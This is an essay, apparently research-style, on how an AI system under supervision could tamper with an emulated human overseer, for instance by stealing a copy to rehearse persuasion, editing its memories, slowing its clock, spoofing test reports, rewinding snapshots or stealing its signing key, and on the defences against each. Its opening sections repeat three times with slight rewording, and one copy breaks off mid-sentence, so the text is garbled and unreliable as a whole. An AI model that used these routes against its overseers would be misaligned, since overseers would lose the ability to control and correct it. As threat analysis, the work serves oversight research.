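# Security of emulated human overseers against tampering by the AI systems they supervise

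## What an emulated overseer is and what counts as tampering

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for running a particular person's mind as software. Engineers would scan the person's brain in fine detail, turn the scan into a computer model, and run the model accurately enough that it thinks and acts as the person would. An emulated overseer is an emulation that checks, approves or stops what an AI system does. No human emulation exists. The report *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* describes the technology as "far outside current capabilities" and leaves open whether it is possible at all.

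The overseer's judgement would depend on a computer, some code and a store of memories, and the AI under supervision might find a way to access any of them. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, linked the general risk of emulation to the contest between attackers and defenders in computer security. They were concerned with stolen processor time and geopolitics. An overseer depends even more on computer security, because it is only valuable if other people can act on its verdicts without redoing the work.

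### How an emulation would work

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) is the roadmap that later reports in the field still start from. The first step is to scan the brain. In the process described in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), technicians fix the brain chemically after death, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick and image each section, usually with an electron microscope. Software then traces the neurons from one section to the next, and people correct its mistakes to produce a wiring diagram. Electron microscopy reveals little about the receptors and ion channels that set how strongly one cell drives another, so researchers have to get the connection strengths from other kinds of microscopy or infer them from recordings of living brains. The brain parameters specify which cells connect, how strongly, and how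 each cell behaves, and they make the emulation a copy of one particular person.

The simulator is the program that computes how the modelled neurons change from one moment to the next. Sandberg and Bostrom express the idea in two lines:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))

O(t) = g(x(t))

Here x(t) is the emulation's full state at time t, including its memories. I is the input, f is the rule that carries one state to the next, and g maps the state to the output O. A simulation only has to reproduce the original's outputs, whereas an emulation has to share its f, so that it gives the same answers for the same reasons.

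Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference between imitation and emulation with a language model that has learned from someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood event that the diary omits, it would probably invent an answer, whereas an emulation would recall the event or report that it had no memory of it. This difference is much of the case for emulated overseers, because an overseer has to judge situations that nobody wrote down in advance.

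Sandberg and Bostrom also suppose that engineers could emulate a brain without understanding it, given enough low-level data and the right update rules. If so, the people guarding the files may be unable to interpret them, and a small malicious change could look like any other number in the file. And because brains are noisy and very plausibly chaotic, even a good emulation diverges from the original, so we can expect it only to act in ways that person might have. Even if the original person survived the scan, then, a guard could not detect tampering just by checking whether that person and the emulation reach the same verdict.

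The brain model needs a simulated body and environment. A body simulator converts its motor signals into movement and sends back sensations, along with chemical information such as glucose levels. An environment simulator supplies the surroundings and is the most convenient place for outside messages to come in. Sandberg and Bostrom cite evidence that sensory or motor deprivation damages thinking and perception within a few days, so removing these simulators to leave less to attack could harm the overseer. Software that they call the "exoself", a term from the novelist Greg Egan, supervises the whole system. It allocates computing power, collects diagnostics, and runs the backups, firewalls and encryption. An attacker who controls the exoself arguably controls the mind inside it.

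Work on human brains has barely begun. The largest piece mapped down to single synapses is about a cubic millimetre, and according to Zanichelli and colleagues, people have fully proofread only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. Whole-brain models exist only for much smaller animals such as the fruit fly.

### Why make an emulation the overseer?

Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* lists speed and copying as emulations' two sources of power in its account of the economist Robin Hanson's book about them. Both would help an overseer. An AI system can produce work faster than any person can read it, but an emulation on fast enough hardware might keep pace. If everyone at a laboratory trusts one engineer's judgement, copying could put an emulation of that engineer at every checkpoint.

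The remaining attraction of an emulated overseer is that it might share human values. In May 2023 the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes ambitious technologies, invited thirty researchers to Oxfordshire to ask whether emulation could arrive early enough to make AI safer. The resulting report, *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), describes emulation as a route to software intelligence that is "human-aligned simply by being based directly on human brains". Its list of possible benefits includes scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI systems that people could not check unaided. The report discusses security in its section on ethics, which covers invasions of an emulation's privacy and the mistreatment of conscious emulations. An attack on an overseer would also harm the emulation, but the larger harm would fall on everyone relying on its approval.

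At that workshop, David Dalrymple presented a plan for creating human uploads (another word for emulations) before 2040, given unlimited funding. He later discussed it with Anders Sandberg, Lisa Thiergart and a host in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* (2023). The host said the plan was appealing because it would run alignment researchers faster, whereas other plans try to make them more productive. An upload of a human might also come with a better guarantee of alignment than a language model.

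## What an emulated overseer is and what counts as tampering

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for running a particular person's mind as software. Engineers would scan a brain in fine detail and use the scan to build a computer model that thinks and acts as the person would. An emulated overseer is an emulation that checks, approves or stops what an AI system does. No human emulation exists yet. *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, a report on how the technology might arrive, describes it as "far outside current capabilities" and leaves open whether it is possible.

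An emulated overseer's judgement would depend on a computer, code and stored memories, and the AI it supervises might find a way to reach any of them. In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) linked the general risk of emulation to the contest between attackers and defenders in computer security. They were concerned with stolen processor time and geopolitics. An overseer depends even more on security, because it is useful only if other people can act on its verdicts without redoing the work.

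### How an emulation would work

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) is the roadmap that later reports in the field still start from. The first step is to scan the brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes how technicians fix the brain chemically after death, cut it into sections often tens of nanometres thick, and image each section, usually with an electron microscope. Software then traces the neurons from one section to the next, and people correct its mistakes to produce a wiring diagram. Electron microscopy reveals little about the receptors and ion channels that set how strongly one cell drives another, so researchers have to get those numbers from other kinds of microscopy or infer them from recordings of living brains. The brain parameters are all the numbers that describe which cells connect, how strongly, and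 how each cell behaves, and they make the emulation a particular person rather than somebody else.

The simulator is the program that computes how the modelled neurons change from one moment to the next. Sandberg and Bostrom express the idea in two lines:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))

O(t) = g(x(t))

Here x(t) is the state, which is everything in the emulation at time t, including its memories. I is the input, f is the rule that determines the next state, and g maps the state to the output O. An emulation must have the same f as the original, so that it gives the same answers for the same reasons, while a simulation only has to reproduce the outputs.

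Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model that has learned from someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary omits, it would probably invent an answer. An emulation would recall the event or report that it had no memory of it. This difference is a large part of the case for emulated overseers, because an overseer has to judge situations that nobody wrote down in advance.

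Sandberg and Bostrom also suppose that engineers could emulate a brain without understanding it, given enough low-level data and the right update rules. If so, the people guarding the files may hold a complete mind that none of them can interpret, and a small malicious change could look like any other number in the file. Because brains are noisy and very plausibly chaotic, even a good emulation diverges from the original and can be expected only to stay within the range of what that person might have done. So even if the original person had survived the scan, a guard could not detect tampering just by checking whether their verdict matched the emulation's.

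The brain model needs a simulated body and environment. The body simulator converts the brain's motor signals into movement and sends back sensations and chemical information, such as glucose levels. The environment simulator supplies the surroundings and is the most convenient place for outside messages to enter. Sandberg and Bostrom cite evidence that sensory or motor deprivation damages thinking and perception within a few days, so removing these simulators to leave less to attack could harm the overseer. All of this runs inside supervising software, which they call the "exoself", a term from the novelist Greg Egan. It allocates computing power, collects diagnostics, and runs the backups, firewalls and encryption. An attacker who controls the exoself more or less controls the mind inside it.

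Work on emulating human brains has barely begun. The largest piece anyone has mapped down to single synapses is about a cubic millimetre. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, people have fully proofread only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. Whole-brain models exist only for much smaller animals, such as the fruit fly.

### Why make an emulation the overseer?

Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* lists speed and copying as the two sources of power in its account of the economist Robin Hanson's book on emulations. Both would help an overseer. An AI system can produce work faster than any person can read it, but an emulation on fast enough hardware might keep pace. If everybody at a laboratory trusts one engineer's judgement, copies of that engineer's emulation could review work at every checkpoint.

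The remaining attraction of an emulated overseer is its values. In May 2023 the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes ambitious technologies, invited thirty researchers to Oxfordshire to ask whether emulation could arrive early enough to make AI safer. The resulting report, *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), describes emulation as a route to software intelligence that is "human-aligned simply by being based directly on human brains". It lists scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI systems that people could not check unaided, among the possible benefits. It covers security under ethics, in terms of breaches of privacy and the mistreatment of conscious emulations. An attack on an overseer would harm the emulation in that sense too, but the larger harm would be to everyone relying on its approval.

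At the workshop, David Dalrymple presented a plan for human uploads (another word for emulations), which he thought might work before 2040 given unlimited funding. He later discussed it with Anders Sandberg, Lisa Thiergart and a host in *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?* (2023). The host proposed running alignment researchers faster instead of making them more productive, and suggested that an upload of a human might carry a better guarantee of alignment than a language model. The participants also argued that when human minds go wrong, they usually do so in recognisably human ways. That seems right for an intact emulation, but it is much less reassuring about one that an attacker has edited, because an edit need not cause a human kind of failure.

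Each part of the case faces serious objections. On values, *3. Uploading*, an essay in a series on AI and ethics, points out that uploads would not be aligned with people in general, because people are not aligned with one another. The argument supports only the use of one carefully chosen person, and a commenter on the Dalrymple dialogue doubted that volunteers for a destructive scan would be typical people.

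Speed depends on hardware. Sandberg and Bostrom expected early emulations to run slower than real brains if computing power turned out to be the bottleneck. The same commenter multiplied a string of guesses (a thousand times as many synapses as a language model has weights, and so on) and concluded that one upload would need 300,000 times the processing power of GPT-4. I would not

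## What an emulated overseer is and what counts as tampering

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for running a particular person's mind as software. Engineers would scan the person's brain in fine detail and turn the scan into a computer model faithful enough to think and act as the person would. An emulated overseer is an emulation that checks, approves or stops what an AI system does. No human emulation exists. *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, a report on how the technology might arrive, describes it as "far outside current capabilities" and leaves open whether it is possible.

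An emulated overseer's judgement would depend on a computer, code and stored memories, and the AI it supervises might find a way to gain access to any of them. In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) linked the general risk of emulation to the contest between attackers and defenders in computer security. They were concerned with stolen processor time and geopolitics. An overseer depends even more on computer security, because its whole value is that other people can act on its verdicts without redoing the work.

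### How an emulation would work

Later reports on brain emulation still start from the roadmap in *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008). *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes the first step, which is to scan the brain. Technicians fix the brain chemically after death, cut it into sections often just tens of nanometres thick and image each section, usually with an electron microscope. Software then traces the neurons from one section to the next, and people correct its mistakes to produce a wiring diagram. Electron microscopy reveals little about the receptors and ion channels that set how strongly one cell drives another, so researchers have to get this information from other kinds of microscopy or infer it from recordings of living brains. The brain parameters are all the numbers that describe which cells connect, how strongly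 they connect and how each cell behaves, and they determine which person the emulation is.

The simulator is the program that computes how the modelled neurons change from one moment to the next. Sandberg and Bostrom express the idea in two lines:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))

O(t) = g(x(t))

Here x(t) is the state, which is everything in the emulation at time t, including its memories. I is the input, f is the rule that turns one state into the next, and g computes the output O from the state. A simulation only has to reproduce the original's outputs, whereas an emulation has to share its f, so that it gives the same answers for the same reasons.

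Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference between imitating and emulating a person with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood event that the diary omits, it would probably invent an answer, whereas an emulation would recall the event or report that it had no memory of it. This difference is a large part of the case for emulated overseers, because an overseer has to judge situations that nobody wrote down in advance.

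Sandberg and Bostrom also suppose that engineers could emulate a brain without understanding it, given enough low-level data and the right update rules. If so, the people guarding the emulation's files may not be able to interpret them, and a small malicious change could look like any other number in the file. Because brains are noisy and very plausibly chaotic, even a good emulation diverges from the original and can be expected only to stay within the range of what that person might have done. So a guard could not detect tampering just by comparing the emulation's verdict with the biological original's, even if the original had survived the scan.

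The brain model needs a simulated body and environment. A body simulator converts its motor signals into movement and sends back sensations, along with chemical information such as glucose levels. An environment simulator supplies the surroundings and is the most convenient place for outside messages to enter. Sandberg and Bostrom cite evidence that sensory or motor deprivation damages thinking and perception within a few days, so removing these simulators to leave less to attack could harm the overseer. The brain model and both simulators run under supervising software, which they call the "exoself", a term borrowed from the novelist Greg Egan. The exoself allocates computing power, collects diagnostics, and runs the backups, firewalls and encryption, so an attacker who controls it more or less controls the emulated mind.

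Work on human brains has barely begun. The largest piece mapped down to single synapses is about a cubic millimetre, and Zanichelli and colleagues count only 104 fully proofread neurons among its roughly 16,000 cells. Whole-brain models exist only for much smaller animals, such as the fruit fly.

### Why make an emulation the overseer?

Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?*, an account of the economist Robin Hanson's book on emulations, lists speed and copying as the two sources of their power. Both would be useful in an overseer. An AI system can produce work faster than any person can read it, and an emulation on fast enough hardware might keep pace. If a laboratory has one engineer whose judgement everybody trusts, it could place copies of that engineer's emulation at every checkpoint.

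The remaining attraction of emulation is that it might preserve human values. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes ambitious technologies, invited thirty researchers to a workshop on whether emulation could arrive early enough to make AI safer. The resulting report, *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), describes emulation as a route to software intelligence that is "human-aligned simply by being based directly on human brains". Its list of possible benefits includes scalable oversight, which means methods for supervising AI systems that people could not check unaided. The report discusses security as an ethical issue, focusing on breaches of privacy and the mistreatment of conscious emulations. An attack on an overseer would wrong the emulation in these ways too, but it would do more harm to everyone relying on the overseer's approval.

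David Dalrymple used the workshop to present a plan for human uploads (emulations), which he thought might work before 2040 given unlimited funding. He later discussed it with Anders Sandberg, Lisa Thiergart and a host in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* (2023). The host suggested running alignment researchers faster instead of making them more productive, and said that a human upload might carry a better guarantee of alignment than a language model. Another argument in the dialogue is that human minds usually go wrong in recognisably human ways. That seems right for an intact emulation, but an attacker's edits need not produce a human kind of failure.

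Critics have disputed each part of this case. *3. Uploading*, an essay in a series on AI and ethics, points out that uploads would not be aligned with people in general, because people are not aligned with one another. The argument from values therefore supports, at most, emulating one carefully chosen person. A commenter on the Dalrymple dialogue also doubted that volunteers for a destructive scan would be typical people.

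An emulation's speed depends on its hardware. Sandberg and Bostrom expected early emulations to run slower than real brains if computing power turned out to be the bottleneck. The same commenter multiplied several guesses, such as a brain having a thousand times as many synapses as a language model has weights, to get a very rough estimate that one upload would need 300,000 times the processing power of GPT-4. An overseer that ran slower than a person would lose most of its value.

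Dalrymple wrote in the comments that uploads from any process he knew of would probably be unable to learn or form memories, and that he was no longer pursuing the idea. Such an upload would not meet Zanichelli and colleagues' standard for even a minimal brain emulation, which requires full plasticity. As an overseer, it would need written notes to know what it had approved the day before, and an attacker could alter those notes.

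Some people doubt the whole strategy. At a 2019 workshop summarised in Wiley's *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* (2019), the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn likened using emulation to keep up with AI to helping horses compete with cars. *a case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that any route to a whole emulation passes through partial ones, which would give AI developers dangerous capabilities before a whole emulation exists. The essayist in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, who took up the subject hoping to reduce AI risk, is now less certain that emulation would help because AI is advancing so fast. An overseer does have to understand what it is approving, though it need not outperform the AI at everything.

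### A training run with an emulated overseer

Suppose a company trains a large AI model in stages. Training stops after each stage, and an emulated overseer receives test results, samples of the model's behaviour and a plan for the next stage. The overseer can question the model before it approves or refuses the plan. It signs its decision with a cryptographic key, a secret number that lets other computers confirm where a message came from. The training machines start the next stage only if they receive a valid signed approval. The overseer runs at twenty times human speed, so a forty-hour working week takes two hours, and the exoself saves a snapshot of it every night. The model in training is the supervised AI, and it would "prefer" approval in the sense that its behaviour may tend towards whatever brings approval about.

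Sandberg and Bostrom's two lines are a fair list of what needs protecting in this arrangement, once we add the clock that sets when each step happens and the key that gives the output its authority.

| Part | What it is in the training run | What a malicious change could achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Files at rest | Brain parameters, snapshots and program code on disk | The overseer starts tomorrow as a slightly different person |
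| Running state | x(t), in the computer's memory | A doubt from this morning has vanished by noon |
| Simulator | The rule f | Thoughts take a wrong turn although every file is correct |
| Hardware | Chips and their built-in firmware | Any program above it may receive false results |
| Messages | I and O | The overseer reads invented test scores, or its refusal never arrives |
| Clock | The pace of t, and the date the overseer sees | It has an hour for work that it believes will get a week |
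| Keys | The secret behind the signature | Somebody else approves the stage |

The boundary between the first two rows is not sharp, because learning changes the strengths of connections, which makes some brain parameters part of the moving state. The last row deserves attention early, because someone who steals the signing key doesn't need to alter the mind. The training could continue even while the overseer, still sane and intact, kept refusing it.

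### Forms of tampering and levels of access

Tampering means any unauthorised change to the overseer's substrate (everything it runs on, from chips to simulator), brain parameters, state, inputs, outputs or clock. It takes five main forms. Editing changes something in place, such as weakening the overseer's memory of a troubling test. Substitution swaps a whole component, for instance by starting a more lenient emulation under the overseer's name. Spoofing fakes a message's origin, so that a report from the supervised AI appears to come from the company's testers. Stalling slows or stops the overseer. In the training run this only causes delay, because silence counts as refusal, but if the company had decided that no answer within a day meant consent, stalling would be enough to get approval. Rewinding restarts the overseer from an older snapshot, so that it loses everything since, including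 any reason to refuse that it has discovered in that time.

How much of this an attacker can do depends on its access level:

- With messages only, the supervised AI can answer questions and submit documents through the channel that the company gave it. It might bury one bad result in ten thousand pages.
- With a stolen copy, it can run a second instance of the overseer elsewhere and find out which explanations persuade it. The real overseer remains untouched.
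- With software on the host, it can act on the computer while the overseer is running, and remove this morning's doubt from memory.
- With influence over the design of the substrate, it can act before the overseer ever wakes up. An AI that helped to write the simulator could have left a flaw that only appears when a certain kind of evidence comes in.
- With physical possession, an attacker or a human accomplice holds the machines, and can cut the power, replace parts or restore old disks.

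These levels are not strictly ordered, because a stolen copy provides knowledge but no control, and someone who influences the design may never have access to the finished machine. Openness complicates the design level further. Eckersley and Sandberg thought open emulation technology would be safer if the computers can be kept secure, and possibly more dangerous if they cannot.

Physical possession of an overseer's hardware may be easier to arrange than it sounds. Sandberg and Bostrom calculate that the parts of an emulation running at human speed must be within 300 kilometres of each other for signals to arrive in time. At twenty times that speed the limit falls to 15 kilometres, so the training-run overseer probably runs in one building. A comment on *A world of competing human emulations* warns that people with private servers could do anything they liked to the emulations on them without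 being detected. The commenter was worried about cruelty, but the same privacy would also help someone who wanted a particular verdict from an overseer.

### Persuasion and the grey zone

Everything the overseer reads changes its state, because it forms a memory, but the change counts as tampering only if nobody authorised it. The company opened the question channel so that the model's answers could influence the decision, so the system has worked when a good explanation turns a refusal into an approval. Honest persuasion means making true statements through the permitted channel, which the overseer has time to check and is free to reject. A lie through the same channel is deception. It can do as much damage as tampering, but human supervisors face it too, and protecting the computer can't prevent it. Forging the testers' report is spoofing, which is a form of tampering.

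Some messages are harder to classify. Suppose an image in a report sets off an abnormal response in the simulated visual system, and the overseer becomes agreeable without having understood anything. The image came through the permitted channel, but it worked more like a drug than a reason, so it seems right to call this tampering. Nobody knows whether such images would exist for an emulation. Coercion is also hard to classify. *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, which is otherwise optimistic about emulations staying loyal to their originals, concedes that torture could probably turn an emulation against its original in nearly every case. Causing pain through the body simulator is plainly tampering, but a written threat to hurt a stolen copy might have much the same effect while using only the permitted channel.

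The most difficult case is rehearsal, in which the supervised AI steals a copy of the overseer, tries a thousand truthful explanations on it, and sends the real overseer the one that worked best. Neither step is tampering by the definition above, because the theft doesn't alter the real overseer and the message is true and goes through the proper channel. Yet together the two steps may let the AI choose the verdict, and a guard who watches only the real overseer would find nothing wrong.

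## Arguments about why a software overseer is exposed in ways a person is not

An attacker could steal a copy of an emulated overseer and rehearse an attack on it, which nobody can do with a living person. *Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) warns that anybody with access to the computer running an emulation could erase or change its mental states, and that somebody could copy it without its knowledge. *Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski, 2022) cites this alongside a warning from the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza that whoever runs a simulated world may have "godlike powers" over the minds in it, and might adjust their psychology, stage apparent miracles and go back to a save point. These writers worry about what an emulation might suffer, but the same powers would also let somebody choose an emulated overseer's verdicts.

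### What each property offers an attacker

The table gives the lowest access level at which each attack seems possible.

| Property | What an attacker gains | Access level | Nearest equivalent against a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | A second overseer to question in private | Enough to read one snapshot | Studying the person's past decisions |
| Reading | Doubts that the overseer has not voiced | A stolen copy | Surveillance or interrogation |
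| Editing | A changed opinion, mood or habit | Software on the host | Bribery or drugs |
| Pausing | An overseer that is absent at the right moment | Software on the host | Sedation or kidnapping |
| Slowing | Less thought behind each decision | Software on the host | Overwork and impossible deadlines |
| Restarting | Another attempt, which the overseer meets as if it were the first | Software on the host, plus an old snapshot | Almost none |
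| Artificial world | Control over all the evidence | Software on the host | Isolation and forged documents |

Copying an emulation would take some effort at first. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 post whose author worked out many of the figures with an AI model, estimates that one emulation contains 3 to 5 petabytes of data. Copying four petabytes over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection would take about five weeks, and a defender might notice the traffic. The post also estimates that running one emulation at human speed takes 10,000 to 40,000 chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100, mostly because the data has to fit in memory. Few thieves could hide a data centre that large. But an AI company may already own that many chips, so a supervised AI that gained control of enough of them would not need to send the copy anywhere. The estimates could also fall a long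 way if engineers learn which synapses they can leave out.

A comment on *a case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* refers to the "security-through-obscurity" that human brains currently have. Outsiders can't get at the connections in a living brain, and they wouldn't know what most of them meant. Scanning puts the connections in a file. Their meaning may stay obscure, but an attacker might not need to understand them. Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, suggests that emulations could read the surface of one another's minds by putting matching brain areas into matching states of activity. An attacker could perhaps use the same method to learn that an overseer had become suspicious.

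Editing is also limited because brains are hard to understand. Hanson assumes that nobody will be able to reorganise an emulated mind usefully, beyond a limited set of tweaks. That would rule out a precise edit, such as deleting the overseer's distrust of one model, but cruder changes could still do harm. The 2026 post points out that common antidepressants alter emotional processing and that benzodiazepines, a class of sedative, impair the formation of memories. It infers that an emulation with slightly wrong rules for learning would resemble the original person after long exposure to a drug, recognisably the same but with a somewhat different personality. An attacker who altered those rules in the simulator could therefore get something like the effect of a drug. A bribed person knows about the bribe and may confess, but an edited overseer could be unaware of the edit and so pass any test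 of its sincerity.

Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer*, which quotes Sandberg, treats control over an emulation's speed as an ethical question, asking whether an emulation would have a right to live in real time. In the training run, the overseer expects forty hours of its own time for a review that lasts two hours outside. If an attacker slows it tenfold and the company keeps the two-hour deadline, the overseer gets only four hours. A person who is tired can feel it and complain, and colleagues notice when someone is absent. The overseer may not notice anything wrong until the deadline arrives earlier than it expected.

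Of the properties that expose a software overseer, the ability to be restarted from an earlier state has the weakest human equivalent. A sedative might stop a person from remembering an afternoon, but it can't return them to the state they were in a week ago.

An emulation's dependence on a simulated world is probably the exposure that matters most in practice. A person who receives a forged report can telephone the tester or walk down the corridor to check it, which the forger has to anticipate. All of an emulation's sensations come through its body and environment simulators, so an attacker who controls them can fake those checks too. Hanson describes using the same property for defence. His emulations agree that others may sometimes place them in simulations they can't tell from reality, so they behave especially loyally in unusual situations, suspecting a test. An attacker could exploit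 this by convincing an overseer that a real approval was only an exercise.

### Eckersley and Sandberg's argument

Five of the seven attacks in the table require the attacker to run software on the host. The chance of an attacker doing so depends on the general state of computer security, which Eckersley and Sandberg put at the centre of their argument about emulation as a whole. They asked whether emulation has predictable features that could make it catastrophically dangerous, and whether any policy could make it safer.

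Much of their answer concerns the order of discoveries. Emulation seems safer to them if it comes sooner, while processors are still slow enough to make its effects more gradual. They also think it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because the initial population of emulations would then be larger. They are less confident about this second prediction.

*Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* argues that emulation is comparatively safe if the owners of computers can generally keep control of them, but more likely to destabilise relations between states if processor time is easy to steal. Presumably this is because an emulation turns computing time into skilled labour, so anyone who stole enough computing time would gain a workforce or an army. According to a thread on a science-fiction forum, *Link; Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, one of the paper's scenarios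 is titled "The Attacker Always Wins".

Open research and open-source software also help only if defenders can secure the computers that run emulations. Eckersley and Sandberg point to some arguments that defenders can, and so tentatively recommend both.

The recommendation therefore rests on a prediction about computers, and Eckersley later described how much work it would take to fulfil. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Peter Eckersley, August 4, 2015* (2015), he sided with the researchers who think that engineers must rebuild hardware from the ground up before systems can be truly secure. Most devices leak information through side channels, which are physical by-products of computation such as running time, power use and radio emissions. Computers also contain smaller computers with designs from the 1980s and 1990s that nobody has rigorously re-engineered to withstand modern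 attacks. He added that companies reward AI researchers for being first to solve a problem, which gives them little reason to work on security. Together with the earlier paper, this suggests that the machines on which openness would be safe did not exist in 2015. 80,000 Hours' *15 expert takes on infosec in the age of AI* still asks whether anyone can protect AI models from sophisticated thieves, and whether AI might improve computer security.

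Several other assumptions become doubtful when we apply the argument to an overseer:

- **The attacker.** Thieves of processor time could be people, states or other emulations. An overseer's likely attacker is an AI system that people already struggle to supervise. The first post in the forum thread expects a highly competent AI to find hacking an upload relatively easy. It is a hobbyist's guess, but it does identify an ordering of events that matters a great deal here, in which advanced AI comes before emulation.
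- **The speed.** Slow processors make emulation's arrival gentler, but they also make an overseer too slow for its job.
- **The standard of security.** An economy can survive a certain amount of stolen computing time. An overseer might approve only a few dozen training stages in its career, and one false approval could be enough for a disaster.
- **What gets published.** Outsiders who can read the simulator's code may find its flaws. Publishing the overseer's brain parameters would give every attacker a copy. A laboratory could open the code and keep the parameters secret, so openness isn't a single decision.

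Another objection to openness would hold even if computers were perfectly secure. According to *a case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, results from research on early forms of advanced AI speed up AI development if they become public, but researchers who keep their results secret are too isolated to solve the alignment problem. It draws a parallel with emulation research. If that's right, answering Eckersley and Sandberg's question about host security only partly settles what to publish.

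### Hanson on stolen minds

Hanson considers theft of the emulation itself in an imagined future where emulations do most of the world's work and anyone with spare hardware can copy them. A few emulations let anybody copy and run them, but most fear "mind-theft", because a thief could torture or enslave the stolen copy, extract its secrets, and profit from training that somebody else had paid for. Hanson thinks many strategies are available to prevent mind-theft, and expects it to provoke great moral outrage and charitable campaigns.

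He also argues on economic grounds that slavery wouldn't dominate this world. Competition between copies pushes wages down towards the cost of renting hardware, so a slave owner saves very little by not paying. This seems right for ordinary labour, but it hardly protects an overseer. Someone who steals an overseer wants to learn what it will approve, and that information could be worth a fortune even if the overseer's labour was worth nothing.

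Hanson also assumes that when emulations arrive, other kinds of AI will be less than halfway to human abilities, so the thieves in his scenario are people or emulations, who are about as clever as their victims. An emulated overseer would exist because AI had become too capable for ordinary supervision, so his confidence that defences will be available may not apply there.

### What defenders gain from software

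Defenders can use most of the properties in the table too. Hanson expects emulations to save archive copies at least every five minutes of their own time, which is every fifteen seconds for an overseer running at twenty times human speed. If each full copy takes several petabytes, an early overseer would probably have to save only what had changed. Even a nightly snapshot would let investigators examine the overseer's mind as it was before a suspected attack, which they can't do with a biological overseer. In the 2015 conversation, Eckersley recommended keeping spare versions of critical systems on computers with no network connection. An attacker who controlled only the main host could not reach a spare overseer on such a machine.

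Guards could also check the stored files for changes by comparing each file's cryptographic hash with a record kept elsewhere. A hash is a short number computed from the file, and changing even one synapse would produce a different number. The guards wouldn't need to understand the brain to do this, so it partly answers the worry that a malicious change would look like any other number. The check works much less well on a running overseer, because its state is supposed to change all the time.

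Auditing may be an emulated overseer's biggest advantage. Hanson points out that archived copies could clarify for a court what an emulation knew and intended. If an overseer approved a training stage that went badly, investigators could restore the snapshot from just before the decision and show it the same evidence. If a human engineer approved the stage because somebody had threatened her family, and gave plausible reasons for approving it, investigators would have no snapshot to inspect and would have to rely on her willingness to talk.

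Hanson also describes a "safe" that would let overseers inspect confidential material. Two emulations each put a temporary copy of themselves into a sealed computer, where one copy can show the other everything it knows. Only a single yes or no comes out. An overseer's copy could examine a company's secrets this way without being able to leak them, and a manipulative document inside the safe could influence the main overseer only through that answer.

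A thief with a stolen copy of an emulated overseer could test it repeatedly for weaknesses, using a fresh copy each time. Repeated testing is harder with a person, who remembers the earlier tests. Eckersley discussed "fuzzers", programs that generate many artificial inputs to find one that makes a system misbehave. Some fuzzers use only the system's answers, while others use its internal values to find the worst cases. He had AI security systems in mind, but engineers could try similar tools on an overseer. Shulman (2012) wrote in *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?* that it would be reassuring if the first widely deployed emulations were mentally stable, loyal and humane. Tests could give some evidence of this before anyone relied on them, though the copies might suffer in the process.

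Finally, guards who distrust the computer an overseer runs on can move the overseer to a different one. A person who suspects that someone is drugging them can leave the building but can't replace their brain.

### Is a digital overseer worse on balance?

The fairest comparison is with a human engineer doing the same job, who would also work through a computer. She reads test scores on a screen and signs her decision with a key stored on a machine. An attacker on that machine could invent the scores, block her refusal or use her key. Seven parts of the training run need protecting, and four of them (the hardware, messages, clock and keys) are exposed in her case too. Using an emulation adds the other three, which are the stored files, the running state and the simulator.

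Future technology could expose people in some of the same ways. Sempreboni and Viganò (2018), in *Privacy, Security and Trust in the Internet of Neurons*, imagine people connecting their brains directly to the internet by 2038. They suggest that an attacker might put malicious code in the connecting device, or impersonate a router to gain access to someone's brain. The scenario is speculative, and the portable two-way device they expected by 2023 did not arrive. But it shows that the risk of forged sensation comes from the connection, so a biological brain with the same connection would also face it.

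For now, an engineer whose computer has been compromised can still visit the machine room or ask a tester in person, and these checks don't pass through that computer. They are less useful if the testers also learn everything from screens, or if the AI produces so much work that nobody has time to visit anyone. An emulated overseer can't make such checks unless its designers provide a way, for instance by giving a trusted person a separate channel to it.

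The comparison also depends on who controls the hardware. Chomanski imagines an undetectable implant that lets its controller remotely alter a person's personality, intelligence and mood, or kill them. A biological person with this implant would be about as exposed as an emulation. He argues that whether it is permissible to put anyone in this position depends largely on what we can expect the controller to do. It would be fine if the controller were perfectly just and clearly wrong if the controller were cruel, but the answer is uncertain for ordinary people.

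Defences such as snapshots, fingerprints and audits also help whoever controls the host. That may be a careful company, but if it is the supervised AI, the AI can restore whichever snapshot it likes and report the fingerprint that the guards expect to see. Sandberg suggested encrypted simulation and tamper-resistant hardware. Chomanski replies that the people who install and enforce such protections are as fallible as the people they are meant to restrain.

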